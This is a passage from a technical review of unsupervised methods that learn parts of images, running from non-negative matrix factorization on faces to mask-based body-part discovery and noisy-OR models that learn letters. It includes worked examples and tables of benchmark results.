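In the 1999 experiment, Lee and Seung used 2,429 hand-aligned photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, and set the number of features to 49. The matrices W and H together hold 136,710 numbers, about 16% as many as the 876,869 pixel values they replace.

They compared NMF with two older methods that also approximate V by WH but put different constraints on the tables. Vector quantization allows only one feature per image, so each feature had to be a whole face that stood for a group of similar photographs. Principal component analysis allows any mixture of features, with positive and negative numbers, but requires the features to be at right angles to one another. Its features also covered the whole face. Some looked like distorted faces, and many had no obvious meaning because they make sense only after other features have cancelled parts of them. Most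 NMF features covered a small area, and they included several versions of mouths and noses.

Lee and Seung also reported that independent component analysis gives whole-face features when it makes the weights independent. They thought independence was the wrong assumption for parts, since the parts of a face tend to occur together.

The features meet some of the criteria for a part. Many different faces share one stored mouth, and raising its weight adds exactly that mouth to the picture. But NMF cannot move a feature within the frame, so a mouth two pixels higher needs another column of W. This is one reason the 49 features include several mouths.

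Lee and Seung expected the method to have trouble with objects seen from very different angles and with bodies whose limbs move. They suggested that such cases would need several layers of latent variables.

### Faces that do not line up

The method was fragile even on faces. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, repeated the experiment on the original photographs and again got local features, but got global features on ORL, a second collection in which the faces are less well aligned. Another group had found the same in 2001 and attributed it mainly to the alignment. This explanation makes sense because the method can't shift its features. If a pixel shows the mouth in one photograph and the chin in the next, no fixed group of pixels can represent the mouth.

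Several researchers responded by building locality or sparseness into the method. Hoyer measured the sparseness of a feature x with n pixels as

(√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

This sparseness measure is 0 when all pixels are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. In the four-pixel example, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. In his version of NMF, the user chooses a sparseness value, and after every step the program replaces each feature with the closest non-negative one that has that value.

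Raising the sparseness setting from 0.5 to 0.75 changed the ORL features from global to local. On the well-aligned faces, Hoyer changed the features from local to global, either by using a setting of 0.2 or by requiring sparse weights instead of sparse features. The user therefore largely decides whether the features are local, so local features obtained this way are weak evidence that the images are made of parts.

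Small features aren't necessarily meaningful either. Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, complained that researchers had judged NMF features only by eye. He tested the method on images built from parts he had chosen. Each 8-by-8-pixel image contained a random selection from 16 horizontal and vertical bars. Plain NMF generally found the bars if brightness added up where they crossed. When a crossing was no brighter than the rest of the bar, as with solid objects, NMF missed many of the bars and often learned random fragments.

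Hoyer's version with sparse features did much better, finding 15.7 of the 16 bars on average from 100 images. It failed when Spratling made two of the bars nine pixels wide and the others one pixel wide, and no version of NMF found all the bars reliably in that test. Using one sparseness setting for every feature pushes them all towards a similar size, which suits faces poorly because hair covers far more pixels than an eye. Spratling thought that some of the published face features roughly matched parts of the face and that others were arbitrary blobs.

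### The Swimmer and its torso

More than one factorization may fit the images perfectly. Suppose that the only images are (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2). Combining the eyes and the mouth with weights 2 and 1 gives the first image exactly, and weights 1 and 2 give the second. But the features could also be the two images themselves, each with weight 1 in its own image. Neither solution contains negative numbers, so requiring non-negativity doesn't rule out either one. This ambiguity didn't arise in the earlier example because images A and B each lacked a part completely.

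*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) gives a general geometric analysis. It treats each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The features span a cone that must contain all the points and stay within the region where no coordinate is negative. If every pixel of every image is above zero, the points lie well inside that region, which leaves room for many different cones. Lee and Seung may have reduced this ambiguity when they prepared their photographs, because they set to zero any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the average of its image.

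Donoho and Stodden proved that there is only one solution, up to the order and scale of the features, under three conditions:

1. Every image is a sum of P parts with non-negative weights, and each part appears in one of A positions.
2. For every part in every position, some pixel is bright only when that part is in that position.
3. The collection contains all Aᴾ combinations of positions.

The number of features must be A × P. Complete sampling matters because it ensures that, for every part in every position, the collection includes many images without that part in that position. These images rule out features that blend the part with something else.

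To test the theory, they drew the Swimmer, a stick figure with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can take four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position from these images, but several of the 16 features also contained a faint copy of the torso.

The torso violates the conditions because it never changes. Every image contains exactly four limbs, so each of the 16 features could include a quarter of the torso, and the quarters would add up to a whole torso. The program could also put the entire torso into each of the four features for one limb, since that limb is always in one of its four positions. Both solutions reproduce the images exactly, as do many others in between. A seventeenth feature could hold the torso, but nothing would force the whole torso into it.

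This is a serious problem for faces and bodies, where most parts are nearly always present. NMF learns from which pixels are bright together, so it cannot separate two things that always appear together in the same place. The third condition is also unrealistic, because no collection of photographs contains every mouth with every nose. Even in the ideal case, NMF splits the Swimmer's four limbs into 16 separate features, with nothing to connect the four positions of one arm.

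### Body parts in photographs

Later methods for photographs predict a mask for each part instead of storing its pixels, so a wing can have a different shape and colour in every picture. They group regions into parts using other evidence, such as which regions keep their colours when a body moves.

Braun, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery by Unsupervised Disentanglement*, trained a model on pairs of images that show the same person in different poses. It has one latent vector for shape and another for appearance, and the masks depend only on shape. Training works roughly like this:

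1. The model predicts masks for both images.
2. It cuts each part out of the second image and encodes its appearance as a vector.
3. It spreads these vectors over the masks of the first image.
4. A decoder has to rebuild the first image from the result.

If mask 7 covers a sleeve in one image and a trouser leg in the other, the sleeve comes out in the wrong colour. Training therefore favours masks that follow the same part from pose to pose. The model could still define parts by colour, with one mask for everything blue, so a further penalty limits how much information the shape vector carries about appearance. When Braun and colleagues removed that penalty, the model no longer labelled torsos consistently. Other penalties favour smooth masks and a single clear label for each pixel. Without these, the whole model collapsed to one constant part.

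The researchers scored the masks by the overlap between predicted and labelled regions, calculated as the area in both divided by the area in either. Two regions of equal size with an overlap of 0.45 share about 62% of their pixels. The labels for people came from DensePose, a network trained with human supervision, so those scores measure agreement with another program. The model could use up to 25 parts, which the researchers matched to the labels in the way that gave the best overlap on a separate set of images. The last column shows the best of three earlier methods, which find single points on the body and need an extra step to turn them into regions.

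| Images | Arms | Feet | Head | Legs | Torso | Overall | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFashion (clothing photographs) | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Exercise | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Penn Action (cluttered backgrounds) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In the clothing photographs, the model found torsos fairly well but never found feet. The bird photographs came from CUB, a standard collection. CUB has no pairs of photographs of the same bird, so the second image in each pair was a warped copy of the first. The model's bird parts had an overall overlap of 0.45 with a small set of part labels made for the study, compared with 0.31 for the best earlier method. The model's overlap ranged from 0.68 for tails to 0.15 for feet.

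*GANSeg* (He, Wandt and Rhodin, 2021) removed the need for pairs by training a GAN on single images, with a generator that had to build each image from masks. The generator first turns random numbers into a group of points for each part. The centre of the group gives the part's location, and its spread gives the part's size. The generator makes masks from these locations and sizes, then fills them using an appearance vector for each part. It generates the background separately. The layers that produce the image receive each pixel's distance from the parts but not its position in the frame, so moving a part's points moves that part of the image.

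The only training signal from the photographs is whether the competing network classifies the generated images as real. Extra penalties keep each mask compact and stop it from vanishing. After training, the generator can produce any number of images with their masks, and He and colleagues used these to train an ordinary segmentation network that works on real photographs. They applied the method, which needs more than about 5,000 images, to faces, birds, flowers and people doing tai chi.

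He and colleagues did not compare the individual masks with parts labelled by people. One of their tests fits a linear formula that predicts labelled points, such as the eyes, from the centres of the masks. On unaligned faces with eight parts, the error was 6.18% of the distance between the eyes, compared with 12.26% for the best earlier part method without labels, so the masks do follow the face as it moves. The other test joins all the masks and measures their overlap with the outline of the whole object, which was 0.63 for birds and 0.85 for tai chi. A model that found the outline and then divided it at random would do equally well on this test. He and colleagues also show failures, including left and right limbs that swap labels and masks that cover a neighbouring region when their own part is hidden.

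### Later scores

By 2025 researchers could start from large vision networks that had already learned, without labels, to give similar codes to similar pieces of objects. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen network of this kind in a system called MPAE. The system is trained to restore photographs with some patches hidden, and it worked best when 90% of the patches were hidden. MPAE computes one vector for each part and one for the background, and fills every hidden patch with the vectors that best match the frozen network's code for that place. A decoder then restores the picture from these vectors and the visible patches. The visible patches supply colours and textures, so the part vectors work best if each one covers a region of similar appearance.

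Earlier unsupervised methods usually assumed that every part appears in every image, which is false when, for example, a branch hides a bird's feet. MPAE requires only that each part appears at least once in a small group of images, and that each image contains at least one part. This looser requirement also lets it train on many kinds of object together.

In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) present Part-DINO, a method that requires no training. A separate program, SAM 3, first finds the object. Part-DINO then divides the object into small regions along its visible edges, averages a frozen network's codes within each region, and groups similar regions into parts. The researchers argue that frozen networks blur the borders between parts because they process images in square patches. In a sample of 26,459 patches, 21.9%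 contained more than one part.

Both studies report two scores, given here as percentages. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much information a pixel's predicted part gives about its labelled part. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the predictions and labels agree on whether two pixels belong to the same part, adjusted so that chance agreement scores zero. Each cell gives NMI, then ARI.

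| Method | CelebA faces, 8 parts | CUB birds, 16 parts | PartImageNet, 158 categories, 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSeg (2021) | 67.3 / 56.2 | – | – |
| MPAE (2025) | 59.6 / 41.7 | 79.0 / 66.6 | 55.1 / 73.5 |
| Part-DINO (2026) | 41.5 / 28.6 | 65.5 / 46.0 | 41.8 / 67.0 |

MPAE is well ahead on birds, where the best earlier method without labels scored 53.5 and 34.0. On faces, the 2021 system still scores higher. Xia and colleagues object that CelebA labels only five points per face, around the eyes, nose and mouth, so its scores can't measure how well masks fit the rest of the face.

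MPAE's own results give a better reason for caution. MPAE has a rule that each part vector should match only very similar regions. With eight parts on PartImageNet, removing this rule raised NMI from 33.5 to 55.7 and ARI from 65.1 to 76.5, but the masks got worse, and in some cases the model just separated the whole object from the background. A high NMI or ARI therefore doesn't show that a model has found parts, and one still has to look at the masks.

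### Wings and letters

When a model labels the wing "part 5" in nearly every one of thousands of bird photographs, it is mostly reusing its ability to recognise wings rather than a stored patch like an "e". MPAE stores a vector that helps it pick out wing-like regions, but it discards its decoder after training, so it cannot draw a wing. Part-DINO stores an average code for each group of regions and has no decoder.

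NMF has almost the opposite limitation. It stores a mouth as pixels, which a person can inspect, but it can place that mouth in only one position in the image.

GANSeg comes closer to a letter model, since it can draw its parts and move them. But it gives each part only one location per image, so it cannot use the same part twice in an image. A bird's head in GANSeg is more like a required feature of every image, with a position and an appearance that vary. This is close to describing an image by its factors of variation, with a separate group for each body part.

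The model is also limited in how it can recombine parts. Braun and colleagues could put one person's clothes on another person's torso in an image. To check that nothing else changed, they measured the pose afterwards, and 66% of the body points were within 5% of their original position, against 38% for an earlier unsupervised method. This is good evidence that the model can recombine the appearances of parts. It can't recombine their shapes, because a single vector determines all the masks. Putting a heron's head on a sparrow's body, for example, would require a separate shape for each part.

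An alphabet also has a definite number of letters, whereas the researchers set the number of parts for these models to 4, 8, 16 or 50, and a bird can reasonably be divided in any of those ways. Rawlekar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which they describe as common to the field.

The best evidence for reuse comes from training on many categories, where a part such as a leg could be shared by many animals. Xia and colleagues compared a model that learned 50 parts shared across all 158 categories in PartImageNet with one that learned four separate parts for each category, or 632 in total. The shared parts scored 55.1 on NMI, compared with 47.6 for the separate ones. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to each separate part being learned from far fewer images.

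## Letters and other repeated shapes in binary images

Parts are easier to find in printed text than in a face, because the same letter recurs many times in nearly the same shape. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues designed the single-layer hierarchical compositional network, the simplest version of their 2016 model, for binary images with repeated shapes like these. Every pixel in a binary image is either bright (1) or dark (0). The network can learn letters from a single image.

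### Patches and placements

The network builds each image from the shared patches in W and the image's own placement switches in S. An operation called binary convolution copies the patches to the chosen positions and joins the copies by OR:

R = min(1, Σ S_f ∗ W_f)

The sum runs over the patches f. The star stands for ordinary convolution, which adds up the copies, and the minimum turns that sum into an OR.

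Suppose that the image is a strip of 8 pixels and that there are two patches of 3 pixels, A = 1 0 1 and B = 1 1 1. Each patch has 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 possible positions. If A's switches are 1 0 0 0 0 1 and B's are 0 0 1 0 0 0, the network builds the strip like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at position 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B at position 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
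| A at position 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Image R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A appears twice, although W stores it only once. A noisy channel then flips a few pixels, with different probabilities for dark and bright ones.

Under the priors, every switch in S is on with a small probability, every pixel in W is bright with another small probability, and all of them are independent. The priors give connected strokes no extra probability, so a patch of scattered dots has the same prior probability as an "e" with the same number of bright pixels.

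Learning means finding the W and S that maximise p(X|S, W) · p(S) · p(W) for the observed image X. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of penalties. Suppose patch pixels are bright with probability 0.1, switches are on with probability 0.01, and noise flips 3% of pixels. Each bright patch pixel adds log 9, or about 2.2, each placement adds log 99, or about 4.6, and each wrong pixel adds log(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. If a letter has 12 bright pixels and occurs twice, storing it once and placing it twice gives a total penalty of about 36. Building both copies out of a one-pixel patch gives over 110, and treating all 24 pixels as noise gives about 83. The sparse priors therefore favour patches that recur, for much the same reason that storing a repeated letter once compresses a page.

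Finding the best W and S is hard. Even the special case in which patches cannot shift, known as Boolean matrix factorisation, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

### Inferring patches and placements together

Many learning methods treat features as parameters. They alternate between inferring each image's latent variables from the current features and adjusting the features as if those inferences were right. The features are random at the start, so their inferred placements mean very little. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues treated the features as latent variables with their own prior, so that one inference procedure could find the features and their placements together.

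This procedure, max-product message passing, breaks the problem into small logical relations. In the strip, pixel 3 could be turned on by any of A's three pixels or any of B's, depending on where the patch lies. Each of these six possible causes is the AND of a switch and a patch pixel, and pixel 3 is the OR of all six.

The procedure then passes numbers, called messages, between the relations and the variables. A message to a variable estimates how much the log-probability of the best overall explanation would rise if that variable were 1 instead of 0. The main steps are:

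1. Give each patch pixel a slightly different random starting value. If all the patches started out identical, they would receive identical messages and never separate.
2. Choose an image pixel at random, and combine its brightness with the current messages from its candidate causes.
3. Calculate a new message for each candidate, and from it new messages for the candidate's switch and patch pixel.
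4. Do the same for the other pixels, and keep going over the image until the messages stop changing or the program reaches a time limit.
5. Add up the messages at each variable, and set it to 1 if the total is positive and to 0 otherwise.

Explaining away happens in step 3. Let m be the evidence from the image pixel, which is about 3.5 for a bright pixel with 3% noise. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the current messages from the rival candidates, and r* the largest of them. The remaining candidate then receives

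min(m + Σ max(0, rⱼ), max(0, r*) − r*)

If the best rival is at −5, the candidate receives the full 3.5. If the best rival is at −2, the candidate receives only 2. If the best rival is at +1, the candidate receives nothing, because the rival already accounts for the pixel.

A similar formula decides how much an image pixel can change a stored patch. If the candidate has support c and its switch has support s, the message to the patch pixel is

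max(0, s + c) − max(0, s)

With c = 3.5, the patch pixel receives 3.5 if s = 2, 1.5 if s = −2, and 0 if s = −5. An image pixel therefore affects a patch only to the extent that the patch might be there. The same rule applies in the other direction, so a patch pixel that is probably dark gives the switch little support.

Message passing finds the exact optimum when the relations form a tree. Here they form many loops, because every patch pixel can affect many image pixels, so the method may fail to converge or may settle on a poor answer. Earlier work on Boolean matrix factorisation had updated all the messages at once and slowed the changes to keep them stable. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that updating one image pixel at a time, in random order, converged faster and needed little or no slowing.

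### Bars, symbols and letters

The researchers tested the network on five artificial pictures whose building blocks are obvious to a person, training it on each picture separately. They compared it with noisy-OR component analysis (NOCA), which they considered the best existing method for the task. NOCA has a similar model, but its patch pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, and it approximates the posterior by treating the latent variables as independent. The original NOCA could not place one patch at several positions, so the researchers added that ability.

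They scored both methods by compression. An ideal code for N bits, of which a fraction p are ones, takes N · H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One can send the picture directly, or send the patches, the placements and a list of wrong pixels. The score is the size of the second message divided by the size of the first, so lower is better. (The caption of the original table prints this fraction upside down.)

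For example, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 10% of them bright takes about 4,690 bits to encode. Suppose it consists of 35 copies of five symbols, each 10 by 10 pixels with 30% bright. The five patches take about 441 bits, and the 41,405 switches take about 408, because all but 35 are off. The total is 849 bits, or 18% of the original.

| Picture | NOCA: size | NOCA: minutes | Network: size | Network: minutes |
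|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bars | 84% | 0.67 | 83% | 0.07 |
| Symbols | 85% | 92 | 11% | 0.42 |
| Clean letters | 98% | 662 | 38% | 25 |
| Noisy letters | 102% | 716 | 73% | 24 |
| Text | 84% | 1,222 | 28% | 31 |

The network and NOCA tied on the two bars, but the network did far better on everything else. It took about half an hour on the text, while NOCA took over 20 hours. NOCA's description of the noisy letters was slightly longer than the picture.

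The network's score of 73% on noisy letters is better than it looks, because random noise can't be compressed. If noise flips 3% of the pixels in the example with 35 symbols, listing the flipped pixels takes about 1,944 bits, so even perfect patches and placements would score about 52%. The reconstruction leaves out the noise, so it also serves as a cleaned copy of the picture.

Compression measures how useful the patches are, but a patch can be useful without being a letter. The half-letters in the earlier example would compress the page almost as well as whole letters. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues judged by eye whether the patches were letters, and did not count how many letters came out correctly. They describe the patches from a single picture as reasonable building blocks that a person would easily find.

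The network has to keep the messages for every image in memory, which limits how many images it can learn from at once. The researchers therefore also processed images in small groups, discarding the messages after each group and keeping only the updated beliefs about the patches. Before each new group, they mixed these beliefs with the original prior, weighted 95% to 5%, so that older evidence would gradually lose influence. On small pictures of five randomly placed characters, one pass through 3,000 pictures took the same time as 100 passes through 30.

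### How much depends on inference

The 2016 comparison doesn't fully explain why the network did better than NOCA, because the two differ in both model and inference method. In *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation*, Dedieu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of the two by training the same model in different ways.

Their model replaces the OR with a noisy-OR, in which a part that is present can fail to brighten a pixel. If z₁ to z_K are the switches for the possible causes of pixel x, then

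p(x = 0 | z) = exp(−θ₀ − θ₁z₁ − … − θ_K z_K)

where every θ is zero or positive. The chance that part 1, when present, fails to brighten the pixel is exp(−θ₁), and θ₀ covers brightness that none of the parts explains. If two parts are present and each fails with probability 0.1, the pixel stays dark with probability 0.01, ignoring θ₀. With every weight either zero or very large, the noisy-OR becomes an ordinary OR. The formula has a longer history in medicine, where an early network used it to relate 600 diseases to 4,000 findings.

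The main test, from *Perturb-and-max-product* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Dedieu and George, 2021), uses 100 images of 14 by 14 pixels, made by placing four features of 5 by 5 pixels at random. The task is to recover both the features and their placements, which is known as blind deconvolution. To imitate a user who does not know the true number and size of the features, the researchers allowed five features of 6 by 6 pixels. That gives 180 feature pixels and 40,500 placement switches, or 40,680 binary unknowns.

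Their own 2021 solution samples all the unknown variables together. It adds random numbers to their scores and then runs max-product message passing, so the best explanation it finds is roughly a random draw from the posterior. A standard sampler that changes a few variables at a time worked when they supplied either the true features or the true placements, but produced nothing meaningful when it had to find both.

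Dedieu and colleagues went back to treating the features as parameters. For each image, their method runs max-product to find a likely set of placements, then adjusts the weights to make that explanation more probable. They compared it with the 2021 sampler and with mean-field variational inference, which gives every switch its own probability and treats the switches as independent. Feature overlap is the ratio used in the body-part tests, computed here between learned and planted features. Because the learned patches were one pixel too large, the score uses the best of the four possible 5 by 5 crops.

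| Method | Feature overlap | Wrong pixels in new images | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-product learning | 0.99 | 2.96% | 0.53 |
| Direct sampling | 0.94 | 6.65% | – |
| Mean-field inference | 0.00 | 23.46% | 24.65 |

Max-product learning recovered all four features exactly in nine runs out of ten and missed one pixel in the other. Direct sampling was exact in seven runs, missed a single pixel in two, and missed two whole features in one. Both methods also filled the unneeded fifth patch. Only max-product learning gave users an easy way to identify and discard that patch, because it assigned it the lowest placement probability in every run.

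Mean-field inference ended with empty patches. An empty patch draws nothing, so the 23% error is the share of bright pixels in the images. Mean-field inference and max-product learning trained the same noisy-OR model on the same data, so this result is strong evidence that the inference method can determine whether a model finds its parts.

Mean-field inference does work on some problems, however. Dedieu and colleagues also tested it on Boolean matrix factorisation, where each part has a fixed position. With 100 pixels and 20 to 60 parts, mean-field inference reconstructed new images slightly better than max-product learning. With 200 pixels and 80 parts, it got about 25% of pixels wrong, the same as an empty model would, while max-product learning got 11.7% wrong. The researchers attribute the failures to poor local optima, solutions that no small change improves although much better ones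 exist.

The 2016 design treated features as latent variables, which was a natural way to learn them along with the placements. These results show that good overlap doesn't require this, since the 2023 method had the best overlap without it. Both successful methods search for placements by considering all the rival causes together.

### Learning with spare parts

In practice, nobody knows how many parts the images contain. A model that allows too few cannot recover them all, but allowing too many turns out to help. Buhai, Halpern and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models*, planted eight parts in sets of 9,000 training images and trained noisy-OR models with between 8 and 128 latent variables. Most of the images had 8 by 8 pixels, and each part always appeared in the same position.

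Their method used the simplest kind of recognition network, a logistic regression that gives each part a separate probability. Dedieu and colleagues repeated the experiment with max-product learning. The table shows how many of the eight parts each method recovered on average with 8, 16 and 32 latent variables.

| Planted parts | Recognition network: 8 | 16 | 32 | Max-product: 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
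| Simple shapes | 6.31 | 7.62 | 7.75 | 6.52 | 7.88 | 7.84 |
| Simple shapes, some pixels flipped | 4.40 | 6.88 | – | 4.30 | 7.76 | 7.84 |
| 8 random pixels each | 3.70 | 5.77 | 7.45 | 6.84 | 7.96 | 8.00 |
| 24 random pixels each | 2.26 | 4.90 | 7.21 | 7.48 | 8.00 | 7.96 |

Doubling the number of latent variables from 8 to 16 helped both methods on every set. For the simple shapes, max-product learning found all eight parts in 26% of runs with 8 latent variables and in 94% with 16. The recognition network's success rate rose from 30% to 74%.

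Extra variables probably don't help just by making it likelier that one of them starts out close to each part. Buhai and colleagues tracked which variable was closest to which part during training and found that the matches kept changing, especially early on. Several variables would compete for one part, or two would each hold a piece of it. In one successful run, two variables still held separate pieces of a diamond after 10 passes through the data, and one of them took another 20 passes to capture the whole shape.

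The leftover variables did little harm. Some were almost never on, and others became near-copies of a part the model had already found. A simple filter removed both kinds, leaving exactly eight variables in all but 255 of the 6,929 runs that recovered all eight parts. The filter discards any variable that is on in fewer than 2% of images, so Buhai and colleagues expect that it would fail when some parts are very rare. With noisy images, a spare variable could also learn the pattern of the noise, leaving the others to fit the shapes.

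With this kind of model, the user needs to set only a generous upper limit on the number of parts. This is easier than choosing the number for the part models for birds and faces, where each extra part divides the object more finely.

### The case against variational autoencoders and GANs

Variational autoencoders and GANs do not learn letters, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues attributed to mixed signs and a failure to explain away. Their tests of the single-layer network do not settle whether that explanation is right, because they compared the network only with NOCA.

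The argument about signs is weaker than it first appears, because a model can learn clean parts despite mixed signs, at least on a small problem where it searches well. Drefs, Guiraud and Lücke (2020), in *Evolutionary Variational Optimization of Generative Models*, planted ten bars in images of 5 by 5 pixels. In some tests the bars were added together and each had a value of 5 or −5, so they could cancel where they crossed. Two models with binary switches still recovered the bars. For every image, the training method kept a collection of likely combinations of parts, produced new ones by recombining them or flipping a switch, and retained the most probable. Forbidding negative weights still helps in other settings, as non-negative matrix factorisation did with aligned faces.

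*Direct Evolutionary Optimization of Variational Autoencoders With Binary Latents* (2020) trained a variational autoencoder with a similar search in place of the usual encoder. From 500 images of 4 by 4 pixels, it learned a decoder in which each of the eight latent variables, switched on alone, drew one of the eight planted bars. The search kept 64 of the 256 possible combinations of latent values for each image, so it was nearly exhaustive, and it would be much harder with 40,000 latent variables. But the result shows that a neural decoder can store parts, and it fits the view that the encoder is a large part of the problem.

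The logistic regression that Buhai and colleagues used as a recognition network found over six of the eight simple shapes, and usually all eight when it had spare variables. The claim that recognition networks cannot explain away is therefore too strong as a prediction of failure. Dedieu and colleagues write that a single forward pass picks every cause consistent with the image, but most shapes have some pixels that no other shape uses. If the pixels unique to a shape A are dark, A is probably absent, however many of its shared pixels are bright, and one layer of weights is enough to detect this. Treating the parts as independent matters only when the image is consistent with either A or another shape B.

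The results only partly support the resulting expectation that recognition networks do worst when parts overlap heavily. With 24 random pixels per part, two parts share 9 on average, and the network recovered only 2.26 of the eight parts. But with 8 random pixels per part, two parts share only one on average, and the network still recovered only 3.70, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

The sources also disagree about whether mean-field inference explains away. Drefs and colleagues write that it does not, and Dedieu and colleagues write that it can, but they seem to mean different things by the phrase. When two shapes could explain the same pixels, a mean-field posterior can settle on one of them. This prevents both from being used to explain those pixels, but it leaves out the other explanation. When patches can shift, every patch at every nearby position is a possible explanation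 for the same pixel, so the risk of settling early on the wrong one is much greater.

The models also differ in reuse, which the 2016 paper discusses less. Reuse is built into the single-layer network, while a standard variational autoencoder might fail to reuse a single "e" even with perfect inference. A fair test of the claim would give both kinds of model the same shared patches and change only the signs of the weights or the inference method. Dedieu and colleagues did this for inference, and their results with shifting patches support the inference half of the argument.

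Some recent evidence also suggests that neural networks form separate features more readily than the 2016 paper implies. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that networks of a suitable depth developed intermediate features that each had a single meaning, without prior information about how the image divides into pieces. The effect was weaker for natural scenes with varied backgrounds. Separate features are not necessarily reusable, so forming them does not amount to learning an alphabet of reusable parts.

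### From artificial pictures to real ones

The successes with planted features come from clean, very small images. These images have no shades of grey, and combining features with OR cannot represent dark pixels occluding bright ones. The user also has to choose the patch size. In the blind deconvolution tests, the chosen size was only one pixel too large in each direction, so the feature size was nearly known in advance. With a patch twice as wide as a letter, the single-layer network might well store common pairs such as "th" as single features.

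Dai and Lücke (2012) had already dealt with some of these problems in *Autonomous Cleaning of Corrupted Scanned Documents*. Their method learned five characters without labels from one real scanned page. The page contained only the letters a, b, e, s and y, and they had deliberately dirtied it with pen strokes and grey spots. In 2016, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they knew of no model that could recover such building blocks without supervision.

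The program cut the scan into 1,379 overlapping pieces and described each piece by its response to edge filters instead of its raw pixels. The model treated every piece as containing one pattern, of one of six types, at an unknown position. Each type had a mask showing which places belonged to the pattern and which to the background. After 25 minutes on 15 graphics processors, five of the types matched the five letters, and the sixth was a blur of other patterns and dirt.

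Dai and Lücke then used the learned letters to redraw the page without the dirt. Their program found all 1,251 characters and did not mistake any dirt for a letter. A commercial text-recognition program read 56.5% of the characters correctly and reported 297 that were not there, although, as they point out, it was not designed for pages like this. Their method also learned Klingon characters as easily as any others.

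These letters are reusable and a person can name them, but the model stores them as edge responses rather than pictures. Edge responses are not enough to print a letter, so the program pastes in the cleanest example it can find on the page. Results were usually good with more than 200 copies of each character and much worse with fewer than 100. Dai and Lücke estimated that learning a full set of letters and numbers would take about 13 pages if all characters were equally common, but realistically about 270 because "z" is so rare in English. That many pages would have taken far too long to process.

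Unsupervised letter learning was therefore not new, but Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues could claim an advance in what their network learned from little data and in how it separated overlapping shapes. More recently, *The Learnable Typewriter* (2023) applied deep networks to whole lines of text, with one version trained without labels and another trained with weak supervision.

Photographs are a harder test because they are not built from a known set of parts, so there are no true parts to check the learned ones against. Drefs and colleagues trained a noisy-OR model with 100 parts on 30,000 binary patches, each 10 by 10 pixels, from a single photograph of grass. They chose noisy-OR because blades of grass cover one another, so their brightnesses do not add together. Many of the learned features resembled curved edges. A curved edge is a plausible piece of a grass picture, but few people would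 pick it out as a building block the way they would a letter.

Small pieces like these could still be useful if a model can assemble them into larger shapes. *The Cooperative Network Architecture* (2024) trained a network only on straight lines. With no further learning, the network combined its stored fragments to represent kinked lines, digits, letters and line drawings. This depends on first learning suitable pieces. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically for a model that adds up a few stored features at a time. Such a model can recover new combinations if it has learned the right features from sufficiently varied data, but its architecture alone does not guarantee this.

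## Hierarchies of parts

A second layer lets a part model build larger parts from smaller ones. Each feature in this layer is a list of features from the layer below and their relative positions, with no pixels of its own. Larger features can share a smaller one, so the model stores a loop once and uses it in a 6, an 8 and a 9.

The second layer also makes new images more plausible. A single-layer network places its patches independently, so even perfect strokes would be scattered over the page. A second layer stores the relative positions that Jin and Geman had to add for their numerals.

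### From template to pixels

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built the multilayer version of their 2016 network by stacking the binary convolutions of the single-layer version, with a pooling layer below each one. A pooling layer moves each active feature by a small random amount. The top of the network stores templates, the largest features, which describe whole images.

The patches A = 1 0 1 and B = 1 1 1 from the earlier strip can illustrate how a two-layer network generates an image, here a strip of 10 pixels:

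1. The network picks a category at random, and then one of that category's templates. With two categories of two templates each, every template has probability 1/4.
2. The chosen template lists A at position 2 and B at position 6.
3. The upper pooling layer moves each patch one step left, one step right or not at all, with equal probability. Here A moves to position 3 and B stays.
4. The lower convolution draws the patches and joins them by OR.
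5. The lower pooling layer moves individual pixels in the same way. Here pixel 5 moves to 6 and pixel 8 moves to 9. Position 6 was already bright, so two bright pixels merge into one.
6. Noise flips pixel 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template without shifts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After moving the patches | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
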